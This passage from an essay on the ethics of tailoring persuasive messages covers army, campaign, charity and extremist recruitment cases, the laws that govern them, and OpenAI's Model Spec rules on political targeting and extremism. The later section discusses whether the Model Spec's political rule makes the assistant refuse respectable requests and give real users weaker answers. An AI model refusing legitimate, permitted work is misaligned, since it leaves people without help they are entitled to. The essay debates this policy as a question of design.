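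A strict consent rule would also forbid much ordinary persuasion. An atheist nephew who mentions the Good Samaritan to his Christian uncle doesn't first ask permission to tailor his argument. Jongepier and Wieland allow for cases like this. They say lost hikers may follow another walker down the mountain without asking if it is obvious enough that the walker wouldn't mind, but two men should ask before following a woman who is alone. They think people who target strangers online are rarely entitled to assume consent.

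Genuine consent can also fail to make persuasion acceptable. Jongepier and Wieland imagine a firm called Oxbridge Analytica that profiles people's moral principles to get a fascist elected. One target, Frank, thinks it over carefully and consents because he likes the cause, but the firm never cared whether anyone agreed. Following the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, Jongepier and Wieland conclude that the firm uses even Frank as a mere means. In their view, the test is whether the sender would stop or change course, at least partly for moral reasons, if the target refused.

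This makes the consent test depend on the sender's attitude, which an assistant can sometimes see even when it can't check whether the target agreed. A user who writes "she's said no twice, find something that gets round it" has shown that refusal doesn't stop them. Someone who asks for a friendly invitation with an easy way to decline has given at least weak evidence that they would accept a refusal. The sender's attitude doesn't resolve the other problem in Frank's case, which is that he can't consent on behalf of the people a fascist government would persecute.

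### The target's situation

A manager asks two people, in the same words, to give £50 to a candidate for mayor. One is a neighbour, and the other is an employee whose contract comes up for renewal next month. The neighbour can say no and forget about it, but the employee may pay without caring who becomes mayor. Even if the manager would never punish a refusal, the employee can't be sure of that.

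The simplest vulnerability test uses a list of groups, as medical researchers have long done. The Belmont Report of 1979, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and the institutionalized. Formosa's *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics* mentions another list that includes children, prisoners, pregnant women and people who enlist in the military. An assistant could apply a list easily, since it would only have to check whether the target belonged to a listed group.

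Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, survey criticisms of listing vulnerable groups. Critics say that the lists have grown until nearly everyone is on one, and that they encourage stereotypes of whole groups as unable to look after themselves. Lists can also miss people. A healthy 45-year-old in the week of a divorce may be much easier to fool than a retired banker of 80, but only the banker is likely to be on a list. *Enriching the concept of vulnerability in research ethics* reports that scholars generally agree they should analyse types and sources of vulnerability instead, but have reached no consensus on how to do this in practice.

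The political theorist Robert Goodin offered an influential alternative in 1985. As Rogers and colleagues explain his view, vulnerability is susceptibility to harm to one's interests, and a person is always vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats. Calling someone vulnerable is therefore incomplete without saying to whom and to what. In an article of the same year, *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin argued that people's special responsibilities to family, friends, clients and compatriots come from the other person's vulnerability, not from voluntary commitments. The more one person's choices can affect another's interests, the more responsibility the first has to protect those interests. Exploitation is a particular danger when one person controls something that another needs and can't get elsewhere.

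On this view, the 19-year-old is more vulnerable to some of the four senders than to others. The charity has no power over them. The army has some if it is the only employer hiring in town. An extremist group may have little at first, but it gains power if its members become the only people they spend time with.

Formosa thinks Goodin defines vulnerability too narrowly, by tying it to depending on somebody for something. People are also vulnerable to attackers they never depended on, such as a swindler who finds widows through death notices. Rogers and colleagues object that Goodin treats how someone became vulnerable as irrelevant and considers only who can now protect them. If the extremist group first talked the 19-year-old into dropping their old friends, for example, its offer of friendship looks quite different from a neighbour's.

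Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human and varies with factors such as age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. For example, a flood may displace an insured family in a rich country for a few weeks, while a poor family elsewhere may never recover. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, oppressive conditions, or badly designed attempts to help that make things worse. The vulnerability caused by the lost job is situational, while that caused by the isolation the extremist group engineered would be pathogenic.

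One objection to judging by vulnerability is that everyone is vulnerable at times, for example when ill, grieving or short of money, so a ban on persuading vulnerable people would leave very few people to write to. Formosa answers that everyone is vulnerable to some degree but some people are much more so, which means a rule can be limited to the serious cases. The rule also works better if it forbids exploiting a weakness instead of forbidding messages to people who have one. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe a persuader who learns that a stranger has an iron deficiency and therefore recommends spinach as a source of iron. The recommendation uses a weakness and raises the question of who passed on the medical information, but it also gives the stranger a good reason to eat spinach.

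Protection can be paternalistic, and it can harm the people it is for. Rogers and colleagues point out that ethics rules have kept pregnant women, children and elderly people out of medical trials, so doctors know less about which treatments work for them. An assistant that refused to write tailored messages to unemployed teenagers would turn away training schemes and youth workers as well as extremists. Rogers and colleagues also argue that the Australian government's 2007 intervention in Aboriginal communities, which followed a report on child sexual abuse, created new vulnerabilities of the pathogenic kind.

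They answer that help for vulnerable people should, wherever possible, restore their ability to act for themselves and involve them in the decision. For an assistant, this would often mean changing the message instead of refusing to write it. The recruiter's text could include the length of service, a note that the offer will still stand next month, and a suggestion to bring a parent or friend to the meeting. But the recruiter can delete those lines before sending. The assistant also won't know about the lost job unless the user mentions it, and experiments would be needed to show whether losing a job makes people easier to persuade.

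### Two combined checklists

Baker and Martinson wrote their checklist for people in advertising and public relations, but it includes much of what all four tests cover. TARES stands for truthfulness, authenticity, respect, equity and social responsibility, and they offer sample questions for each. The table below applies a simplified question for each principle to the recruiter's loyalty message, which praises the 19-year-old for sticking by people and invites them to meet soldiers who do the same.

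| Principle | Question for the recruiter | Answer for the loyalty message |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Will the reader feel deceived on learning the whole truth? | Probably not, if the recruiter is frank at the meeting about the years of service |
| Authenticity | Do I believe in this, and would I say it to people I love? | Yes, for a recruiter who would say it to a younger brother |
| Respect | Does it appeal to the reader's better side and leave them free to choose? | Yes |
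| Equity | Do we know equally much, and if not, have I made up for the difference? | No. The recruiter understands the contract and knows about the lost job, and the reader may not realise that the recruiter knows |
| Social responsibility | Is this good for society? | Depends on one's view of the army and its wars |

The recruiter could deal with the equity problem by adding a few words: "Someone told me you'd lost your job. You'd be signing up for years, so take your time." The only item left on the checklist is social responsibility. A pacifist will say the pitch fails it, and someone who thinks the country badly needs soldiers will say it passes. An assistant can't use the rest of the checklist to decide which of them is right.

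The late-night message is easier to judge. Baker and Martinson say that an appeal violates equity if the persuader wouldn't think it legitimate when aimed at them. Few people would think it fair if a stranger timed a message for the evening they were most likely to give in. The extremist group's message also fails, because it violates social responsibility however politely the group words it. But to reach these verdicts, an assistant must already know about the timing of the first message and the group behind the second.

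In other cases the principles conflict or only restate the question. A donation would help hungry neighbours but leave the unemployed donor shorter of money, so the charity's appeal may do well on social responsibility but badly on respect for the donor's interests. Under equity, Baker and Martinson say that "vulnerable audiences must not be unfairly targeted", but this doesn't settle whether it is unfair to write to a 19-year-old who has just lost a job. Authenticity is hard to apply to the political campaign because persuaders are supposed to believe personally in what they promote, and a hired copywriter may not. An AI assistant can't test the message by imagining saying it to its younger brother, because it doesn't have one. If the persuader is the user, the assistant has only the user's word for what they believe.

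Baker and Martinson acknowledge that the test doesn't settle every case. They treat its principles as duties that hold unless they conflict, and in a conflict they want persuaders to weigh the context and use their moral intuition. That may suit a professional working on one campaign, but a company writing a policy needs thousands of similar requests to get similar answers. Lee and Cheng, in *Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads*, did apply the test to 826 television ads from a collection held by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But they were judging finished ads for a cause that few people dispute, whereas an assistant has to judge a request before the message exists.

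Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander end their list of principles with a golden rule: the makers of a persuasive technology should never try to persuade anyone of something that they themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of. They support the rule with Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the persuader or the target would want the persuasion to benefit both.

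The recruiter can work through the other principles, which come earlier in the list, in order. The outcome principle is satisfied unless one objects to the army itself, because enlisting is not usually wrong when people do it unprompted. The recruiter's motives must be acceptable in more traditional persuasion, and the recruiter must take responsibility for any reasonably predictable results, such as a recruit who regrets signing. Privacy is more of a problem, because the rule is to respect other people's privacy at least as much as one's own, and most recruiters wouldn't want a stranger to keep a note about their own dismissal. The message contains no misinformation, so it satisfies the accuracy principle.

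The disclosure principle requires persuaders to reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. This exception could apply so often that the rule has little effect. Army recruiters, charities and campaigns all think their goals are ethical, and disclosure is most likely to undermine the goal when the target would object to the method.

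A recruiter who enlisted at 19 and never regretted it easily passes the golden rule. So does a sincere extremist, who may be grateful to whoever recruited them. A fundraiser with a comfortable salary would agree to be talked into a monthly donation that the 19-year-old can't afford. The rule gives a better answer if the fundraiser imagines being 19 and out of work, but it doesn't specify how much of the target's situation to imagine, or whether to adopt the target's beliefs too. Its wording also concerns what people are persuaded of more than how they are persuaded. A recruiter could consent to being persuaded to enlist but strongly object to the late-night message.

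Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander recognize that people might consent to being persuaded of things that others find deeply wrong, and give abortion as an example. They rely on their other principles, especially the one about outcomes, to limit the damage. But people who disagree about abortion disagree about whether the outcome is wrong. They also suggest treating their principles as risk factors, so that a design becomes more suspect with each one it violates, but they don't say how many violations are too many. The loyalty message probably violates the privacy principle and perhaps the disclosure principle, so it is somewhat suspect, and the assistant still has to decide what to do.

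It is also unclear whose consent counts when an assistant drafts the message. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander argue that programmers are more accountable for persuasive software than an artist is for painting a billboard, and that they shouldn't act as mercenaries. But the engineers who built a general-purpose assistant have never seen the recruiter's request. They can apply the golden rule only to the policy, by asking what strangers should be able to request if the engineers themselves might be the targets. They would probably allow the loyalty message and forbid the late-night one, even though the wording is the same.

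## How army, campaign, charity and extremist recruiters tailor their appeals, and the rules that bind them

Armies, campaigns, charities and extremist groups were tailoring their appeals long before AI assistants existed, so lawmakers, regulators and courts have already had to decide which appeals to allow. Their rules draw on all four tests, but the weight of each test depends on the kind of sender.

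Much of what the public knows about how recruiters tailor their appeals comes from leaked briefs, fines and trials. These sources are good evidence of what a particular organisation did, but not of how common such conduct is, because newspapers rarely report on recruiters who behave well.

### Armies

Recruiters often learn about a target from other people. In a 2004 handbook, the US Army Recruiting Command advised recruiters in schools to get to know influential students, such as the captain of the football team. These students might never enlist, but they could point recruiters to others who would.

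Advertising campaigns rely more on market research. In 2017 the British Army and Capita, which handled its recruitment, wrote a brief for the advertising agency behind the "This is Belonging" campaign. The brief became public through a freedom of information request, according to *Army recruitment practices exploit and widen class divisions* by ForcesWatch, a British group that criticises military recruitment. The brief gave the core audience as "16-24, primarily C2DE", C2DE being market researchers' shorthand for the lowest three social and economic groups. But the Ministry of Defence had said that its advertising was for people of all backgrounds, as The Guardian's *British army is targeting working-class young people, report shows* pointed out.

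ForcesWatch's *British army ‘explicitly targeting’ working-class recruits, say critics*, a repost of a later Guardian article, gives more details of the brief. Research on serving soldiers had found them ambitious, fond of risk, keen on money but bad at managing it, and likely to be influenced by the people around them. The brief listed target cities, many in northern England, and said posters had worked well in gyms, pubs and sports centres. It advised against showing the adverts before war films. Critics thought this advice was meant to protect a sanitised picture of army life, while the Army said it didn't want recruits who relished violence.

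The list of traits described people who had already enlisted, though critics read it as a list of weaknesses to exploit. The campaign's theme was belonging, not debt. The brief shows that the Army knew its typical recruit was bad with money, but not that any advert used this.

Isabelle Guitard of the charity Child Soldiers International made a better argument against the campaign. If enlisting young were such a great opportunity, she said, the Army wouldn't need to aim its adverts at children with few options. One could reply that any employer offering paid training should advertise where jobs are scarce, since people there have the most to gain. Both arguments depend on whether enlisting at 16 is good for the people who do it, which can't be determined from a marketing brief.

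The timing of some adverts is harder to defend. The Independent reported that the Army had paid for Facebook adverts aimed at 16-year-olds around the day they received the results of their GCSEs, the national exams British pupils take at that age. In one advert from August 2015, the Army told them that, whatever their results, "you can still improve yourself in the army". Child Soldiers International accused the Army of preying on teenagers at a time of great stress. The Army spent £1.7 million on social media advertising between 2015 and 2017, according to Privacy International's *British army advertising targets teens on GCSE results day*.

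This resembles the recruiter's late-night message but, unlike that message, it has an innocent explanation. Many 16-year-olds decide what to do next on results day, and few people would object to a local college advertising that morning. The Army could have made that explanation more believable by adding that the offer would still be open in a month.

The British Army (2023) later announced a gentler campaign, "You Belong Here", after finding that 59% of young people didn't believe they would fit in. The campaign tried to answer a doubt that many people shared, and the only question about its content is whether the answer was true.

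The rules on army recruitment mostly concern age. The British Army's *Field comms*, its published policy on contacting people, rules out contact with anyone known to be under 14. From 14 to 16, young people can get general information if a parent or guardian agrees. The Army does not send messages meant to start the recruitment process to anyone younger than 15 years and 9 months, though it will answer their questions about its sixth-form scholarships. An advert aimed at 16-year-olds on results day satisfies this policy.

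The international rules are in a treaty known as the Optional Protocol on the involvement of children in armed conflict, which the United Nations adopted in 2000. It forbids states to conscript anyone under 18. They may accept younger volunteers, as Britain does from the age of 16, if four conditions hold:

- the recruit is genuinely volunteering
- the recruit's parents or guardians have given informed consent
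- the recruit knows fully what duties military service involves
- there is reliable proof of the recruit's age

States must also do what they feasibly can to keep soldiers under 18 out of direct fighting. Armed groups that don't belong to a state may not recruit anyone under 18, even if the recruit and the parents consent. The treaty therefore combines content, consent and vulnerability tests for state armies and applies a sender test to other armed groups.

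These protections end at a set age, so they cover a 17-year-old with a good job and supportive parents but not a 19-year-old who lost a job this afternoon.

### Campaigns and Cambridge Analytica

American campaigns use voter files to send different messages to different voters. These files are built on official registration records and show who voted in past elections, but not whom they voted for. Campaigns can add data that brokers sell about people's purchases and households.

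Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that filed for bankruptcy in 2018, also wanted to use each voter's personality. According to the complaint in the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the firm and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid Americans a few dollars to answer a survey and let an app collect data from their Facebook profiles. Half of the participants initially refused the app access. The survey then promised that the app would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which links directly to the person's profile.

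The app also collected data on participants' Facebook friends, which Facebook allowed at the time. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which gave it data on 50 to 65 million others who had never seen the survey. Kogan used the participants' survey answers and "likes" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone, so the friends could also be scored on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. He generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score. The last step was to match the scores to voter records.

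Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case* reports that the Federal Trade Commission found in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people. The National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* explains that the Commission's rules let it treat the allegations as facts because the company had never answered the complaint. No one contested this account in a hearing, but it mostly matches what British investigators found when they seized the company's computers.

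Those investigators, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) confirmed that the company had combined Kogan's data on about 30 million American voters with a larger database of its own. The combined data linked voters' names, addresses and ages to predictions about their party, voting habits and personality.

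The ICO found the company's technology much less impressive than its salespeople had claimed. The company advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. It mostly used well-known methods and free public software libraries. Its personality predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. Some of its staff doubted the predictions and worried that its leaders' public statements didn't match what the company did.

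The ICO also could not establish whether any campaign had used specific data from Kogan. It suspected that the data had played some part in the 2016 US presidential election, and found evidence of similar models in work with Republican National Committee data. It found no involvement by the company in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early work on membership data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum because the data he had passed on was about American voters.

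This is often described as clearing the company. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and that informed critics had never made the allegation it supposedly disproved. The evidence also had gaps, since several senior figures refused interviews and some devices were encrypted or damaged. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it couldn't obtain the company's communications, which the British had seized. But the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told a UK Parliament hearing that the committee had never asked her office for the evidence.

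The more important limit is that the ICO was investigating how the company handled data. It did not compare voters who saw the adverts with similar voters who didn't, so we can't learn from its letter how many votes, if any, the company changed. The letter gives good reason to distrust the company's boasts, but the adverts could have had an effect despite the company's weak predictions.

Investigators could establish that the participants had agreed because of a false promise and that nobody had asked their friends for consent. This would be just as wrong if the personality scores had been worthless or if every advert had been true.

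Other campaign targeting was more ordinary. The ICO found that Vote Leave, the main campaign for leaving the EU, gave personal data to a Canadian company, AggregateIQ. The company used Facebook's standard tools to find "lookalike audiences", other users who resembled the people on a list. Denham called new campaign technologies "positive developments" because they help parties reach groups that traditional campaigning misses, but thought they would succeed only if voters trusted how parties used their data.

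### What EU campaigns may do with personal data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which has applied in full since October 2025, allows campaigns to use personal data to target online political adverts only under three conditions. The organisation in charge of the data must have collected it from the person concerned. That person must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. The targeting also may not involve profiling based on special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and health.

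The last condition holds even if the person explicitly consents, evidently because the EU didn't think consent was enough protection when a campaign wanted to build a profile from someone's religion. The regulation also bans targeting people whom the advertiser knows with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below voting age.

Suppose a campaign in an EU country wants to send a paid online advert to the 19-year-old who has lost a job, values loyalty and distrusts politicians. The campaign could probably use the job loss if the 19-year-old mentioned it to them and gave separate consent, but it can't if a friend passed the information on, because it didn't come from the 19-year-old. Distrust of politicians is arguably a political opinion, so the campaign couldn't build a profile on it even if the 19-year-old disclosed it and consented.

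A party may still send newsletters to its members and subscribers without meeting the three conditions, provided it doesn't use their data to decide who gets which message. Pulse-Z reports that building a legal database of potential voters has become nearly impossible in practice.

Targeted adverts must come with an explanation. The recipient should be able to find out which groups the campaign targeted, what kinds of data it used and why, and whether it used an AI system to target or deliver the advert. Journalists and researchers can ask for the same information, which should make it easier to catch a politician who promises different things to different people. Openness may also make people less accepting of a campaign's outreach. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), people in the US and UK judged outreach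 less acceptable when it was openly persuasive or run by AI.

The regulation doesn't affect the content of political adverts, so a frightening and misleading advert can satisfy all three conditions, and only national law might stop it. Its sender test is narrow. In the three months before a vote, companies may sell political advertising services only to EU citizens, permanent residents who can vote in it, and organisations that are established in the EU and not controlled from outside it, whatever party or cause they support.

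The conditions on targeting apply to online adverts that use personal data, not to the door-knocking scripts or paper letters an assistant might also write. They restrict the people who hold the data and deliver the advert more than whoever drafts the text. But an assistant asked for the draft can at least see when a user wants a version aimed at people the campaign has inferred to be Catholic.

### Charities after Olive Cooke

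Charities group donors by what they have given before and what they might give next. The ICO's *Charity fundraising practices* describes charities that hired companies to look into donors' incomes, house values, lifestyles and circles of friends to find the richest. The companies also identified people who seemed likely to leave the charity money in their wills. The regulator says donors were "oblivious" to this.

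Britain's ICO fined 13 charities between December 2016 and April 2017 for breaking the law in handling donors' information. The first two were the animal charity RSPCA (£25,000) and the British Heart Foundation (£18,000). WiredGov's *ICO investigation reveals how charities have been exploiting supporters* quotes the Commissioner as saying that the law applies "irrespective of how altruistic the organisation's motives might otherwise be". The Commissioner thus plainly rejected a test based on who the sender is. The charities' cause did seem to affect the penalty, since the fines could have been ten times as large.

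Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol, died in May 2015. She had sold poppies for the Royal British Legion for 76 years, and newspapers reported that charities had "hounded" her with requests for money. The British government asked the Fundraising Standards Board, which regulated charity fundraising at the time, to investigate.

The Fundraising Standards Board's *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke's case* (2016) did not find that charities had caused Cooke's death. Her family told the board that they didn't hold charities responsible, but that the number of requests had upset her. The coroner concluded that she had taken her own life and said she had suffered from low mood and depression for years, according to The Independent's *Olive Cooke inquest*. In BBC's *Olive Cooke death*, a friend said he wouldn't blame the charities entirely but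 that she had been under pressure.

The board did find that charities sent her a very large amount of post. Of the 1,442 organisations that answered its questions, 99 had her details, and they sent her an estimated 119 items in 2000 and 466 in 2014. The board thought this was probably only about a sixth of what she received from all charities. Her generosity increased the volume, since the charities she supported regularly tended to write more often, and some passed her name on.

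Twenty-four of the 99 had shared her details with others. Twenty-one of these said they had permission, but in almost every case they meant that she hadn't told them not to. Only 14 of the 99 put a box in every mailing for her to tick if she wanted the letters to stop. Five had a record of her asking them to stop.

Every letter she received could have passed a test of its content. Each charity wrote to her about six times a year on average, and the board acknowledged that a charity had no way of knowing how many others were doing the same. AI assistants could repeat the problem on a larger scale, because an assistant that helped all 99 charities in separate conversations would have no more information about the total than they did.

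In response, the fundraising profession's code dropped a phrase allowing charities to use "reasonable persuasion" and replaced it with clearer limits on intrusion and pressure. According to the Fundraising Regulator's guidance, people can also now use a central service, the Fundraising Preference Service, to tell charities to stop contacting them.

The current rules are in the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025). Fundraisers must not mislead donors by leaving things out, being unclear or exaggerating. They must not put "undue pressure" on anyone, and must end a conversation when asked. Charities must not sell or share a person's data without their consent. According to Willis's *Fundraising Regulator publishes a new Code of Fundraising Practice*, under new guidance, fundraisers should also not be manipulative or try to make people feel guilty. That could be hard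 to follow when a charity's honest description of a famine makes most readers feel guilty anyway.

The code's rule on vulnerability is the most useful of these for an assistant. It forbids taking advantage of a donor's "trust, lack of knowledge, apparent need for care and support, or vulnerable circumstances". Withers' *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for donors in vulnerable circumstances* quotes the regulator's definition of vulnerability as being "especially susceptible to harm". The rule therefore depends on a person's circumstances and how the fundraiser uses them, rather than on a list of groups that charities should leave alone.

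It also doesn't require fundraisers to assess every donor's capacity to decide, but they should be alert to signs that someone can't make an informed decision. If they see such signs, they must refuse the donation, and if they find out later, they must return it. A charity could therefore write to the unemployed 19-year-old, but it shouldn't treat the lost job as a reason to expect a quick yes. An assistant could follow much the same rule by acting on what the user has typed about the target without asking for a medical history, although it couldn't return the money afterwards.

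### Extremist groups and the programmes against them

For *Radical Islam Rising* (2005), the political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz interviewed members of al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group that the government later banned. He argues that people become open to such a group when a crisis, such as a lost job, a death in the family or an experience of racism, unsettles their beliefs. Activists looked for people in this position and presented the movement as an answer to whatever was troubling them.

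At the 2015 trial of Brusthom Ziamani in London, jurors heard that members of al-Muhajiroun had given the teenager money, clothes and a place to stay after he had to leave his family's home. They convicted Ziamani, who was 19, of preparing an act of terrorism. Online, recruiters can offer company instead. J. M. Berger, a researcher on extremism, wrote in 2015 that Islamic State's supporters surrounded newcomers with attention on social media and encouraged them to withdraw from people who might object.

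It is hard to tell how much this attention matters. Defendants have a motive to say that others led them astray. Marc Sageman's *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004) found that most of the militants it studied had joined through friends or relatives, who presumably didn't need a profile of them. Most people who are lonely, angry or out of work never join a violent group, so loneliness and grievances don't help much in predicting who will.

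Whether it is legal to help such groups depends mainly on who they are. American law forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign organisations that the government has listed as terrorist, even if the purpose is peaceful and the content truthful. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could forbid people from teaching a listed Kurdish group, the PKK, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court reasoned partly that such help might give the group legitimacy and free its resources for violence. It did not extend the ruling to people who speak in a group's favour independently.

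Britain restricts extremist appeals based on both the group they support and their content. Inviting support for a banned organisation is a crime, and a court jailed the preacher Anjem Choudary for it in 2016. A separate law forbids statements that encourage terrorism, whoever makes them. The recruit's agreement is no defence to either crime.

With a list of banned groups, an assistant doesn't have to decide for itself which causes are extremist. But new groups are not on any list, and recruiters can leave out their group's name.

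People who work against extremism tailor their messages too. Google's Jigsaw unit and a company called Moonshot developed the Redirect Method, which showed adverts to people whose searches suggested an interest in Islamic State. The adverts led to videos that undermined the group's claims. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, arranged for former extremists to send private Facebook messages to people who seemed drawn to extremist groups.

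Both projects used signs of attraction to extremism to choose their targets, without asking permission first. A strict consent test would forbid them, as would a rule against tailoring messages to isolated or aggrieved people. Britain's Channel programme, which offers support to people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, does need the person's consent, or a parent's for a child. But somebody has to approach the person before they can consent, and a good first approach will probably take account of what is troubling them.

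### The existing rules and the four tests

In these cases, all four kinds of recruiter look for something that matters to the target, often something the target lacks, and present their organisation as a way to get it. Even the theme can be the same, as when the British Army advertised belonging and al-Muhajiroun offered it to a teenager who had nowhere to live. The rules differ because lawmakers and regulators worried about different harms, such as children going to war, secret profiling of voters, pressure on generous people and terrorism.

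These cases don't show that most army adverts exploit stress or that most charities investigate their donors' friends. The cases are also mainly British and American, and practices in other countries may be quite different. Groups that nobody has prosecuted or infiltrated may recruit in ways researchers don't know about.

An assistant can't simply copy the rules either. Rules about consent and data suit organisations with the power to investigate. The ICO seized servers, the Fundraising Standards Board questioned more than a thousand charities, and EU authorities can demand an advertiser's records. An assistant that has only the user's request can more easily apply the rules on misleading omissions, pressure, and taking advantage of circumstances the user has described.

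| Sender | Content test | Sender test | Consent test | Vulnerability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Recruits under 18 must be fully informed of their duties | State armies may take volunteers under 18, but other armed groups may not | Under-18s must volunteer freely, with a parent's or guardian's consent | Age limits only |
| Political campaign (EU) | None in Regulation 2024/900 | Limits on foreign sponsors for three months before a vote | Explicit, separate consent to the use of data for online targeting | No targeting of people known to be at least a year below voting age |
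| Charity (UK) | No misleading omissions or exaggeration, and no undue pressure | None based on the cause | Consent to sell or share data, and a right to stop contact | No taking advantage of a donor's vulnerable circumstances |
| Extremist group | UK ban on encouraging terrorism | US and UK bans on supporting listed groups | None, since the recruit's agreement is no defence | Armed groups may not recruit anyone under 18 |

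## What AI companies' policies and the EU AI Act prohibit

AI companies usually publish a usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with the model and its output, as well as a behaviour specification for the model itself. The difference matters when an assistant drafts a message, because the assistant can write something harmless-looking without knowing that the user will send it to 40,000 people. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says that spamming and scamming are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on other safeguards against them, such as monitoring for unusual activity.

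### Political persuasion in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The ban covers advice as well as finished messages. It is a "root" rule, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

OpenAI uses the word "manipulate" very broadly. One of the forbidden requests is for an ad that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party, which most philosophers of manipulation would at least find suspicious. Another is for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. That request doesn't involve fear, deceit or weakness, but the model would have to refuse it because of the intended readers, even if the letter consisted entirely of good arguments, honestly put.

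The assistant can write a persuasive speech for Candidate X because the speech isn't aimed at anyone in particular. It should refuse to write the letter to John, the neighbour, and offer one that isn't personally targeted. Instead of the anti-government posts for young Britons, it should offer non-political posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience.

This rule would prohibit some persuasion that seems respectable. A speechwriter who asked ChatGPT for something like Bernie Sanders's speech at Liberty University would be asking for political content aimed at a religious group. The rule would also cover the atheist nephew's letter reminding his Christian uncle of the Good Samaritan if the letter were about refugee policy instead of the uncle's spare room.

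In one of OpenAI's examples, the 41-year-old father consents to persuasion by asking the assistant to change his view of Candidate X. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to refuse flatly or to launch into an argument that Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy, the subject he cares about most. In the approved answer, the assistant tells him that it can't engage in tailored political persuasion, then gives him information relevant to his interests and the arguments that supporters of Candidate Y generally make.

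OpenAI's reason is that the user could be an impostor, which is an objection to the evidence for consent rather than to consent itself. As a result, a user who really is a 41-year-old father gets a weaker answer than he asked for.

The approved answer is also partly tailored. It includes the words "As a parent with young daughters, you might also be interested in", so the assistant still chooses topics to suit him. Health educators would call this content matching. An impostor could also forward this answer to the real target, but would have to strengthen the arguments without the assistant's help.

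The public may prefer a looser rule. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to contentious prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed more in some areas, including political content. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants favoured allowing tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individualized targeting. OpenAI points out that people who judge one answer at a time may not consider such wider effects. That is a fair point about the survey, but the same reasoning would justify overruling the public on almost anything a model does millions of times.

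The rule also has a gap. The Spec classes targeted political content as restricted content, which the model may translate, paraphrase or correct if the user supplies it, as long as the model adds nothing new that the rules forbid. A campaign worker who had already written the letter to John could apparently have ChatGPT translate it into Spanish. OpenAI reasons that the extra harm is minimal because the user already has the text. This is less convincing for persuasion than for a chemical recipe, since a translated letter can reach people who couldn't read the original.

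These details come from the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. Neither summary mentions the political rule, so it is probably still in the Spec.

### Violent extremism

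OpenAI has a separate rule for violent extremism. The model must not create anything that praises, endorses or aids an extremist agenda that promotes violence. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS. The model should refuse rather than write it with a disclaimer, and a pamphlet for the general public would be just as unacceptable. This rule depends on the cause being promoted, whereas OpenAI's political rule treats every party and candidate alike.

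The model can still discuss extremism critically. Instead of writing the pamphlet, it can explain how such pamphlets persuade people with an "us vs. them" story, a promise of belonging and pressure to act quickly. It can also list warning signs and suggest how families might respond.

OpenAI wants its model to discourage users who seem drawn to an extremist group, without lecturing them. For example, if a user is considering joining ISIS because it supposedly defends traditions, the model should tell them what ISIS does, warn them about the legal consequences and suggest that they talk to someone they trust. This means the model should try to change a vulnerable person's mind even if they haven't asked it to, at least when the alternative is joining a terrorist group.

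The right response is less clear when a youth worker asks the model for a message to a particular teenager who is drifting towards a violent political movement. The extremism rule gives no reason to refuse. But the message would target an individual's political views, and the political rule contains no exception for good causes.

### Campaigning and the criterion of scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, ban using its services for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to stop people voting. Read literally, "campaigning" would include helping a candidate with a speech. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help article updated in late 2026, defines it more narrowly as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied.

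Campaigns may still use the models for:

- internal memos, briefings and event planning
- summaries of research, public records and polling for their own staff
- coding, accessibility, cybersecurity, compliance and administration
- speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver
- slogans and themes that a person will deliver
- analysis of data for budgeting, policy and trends

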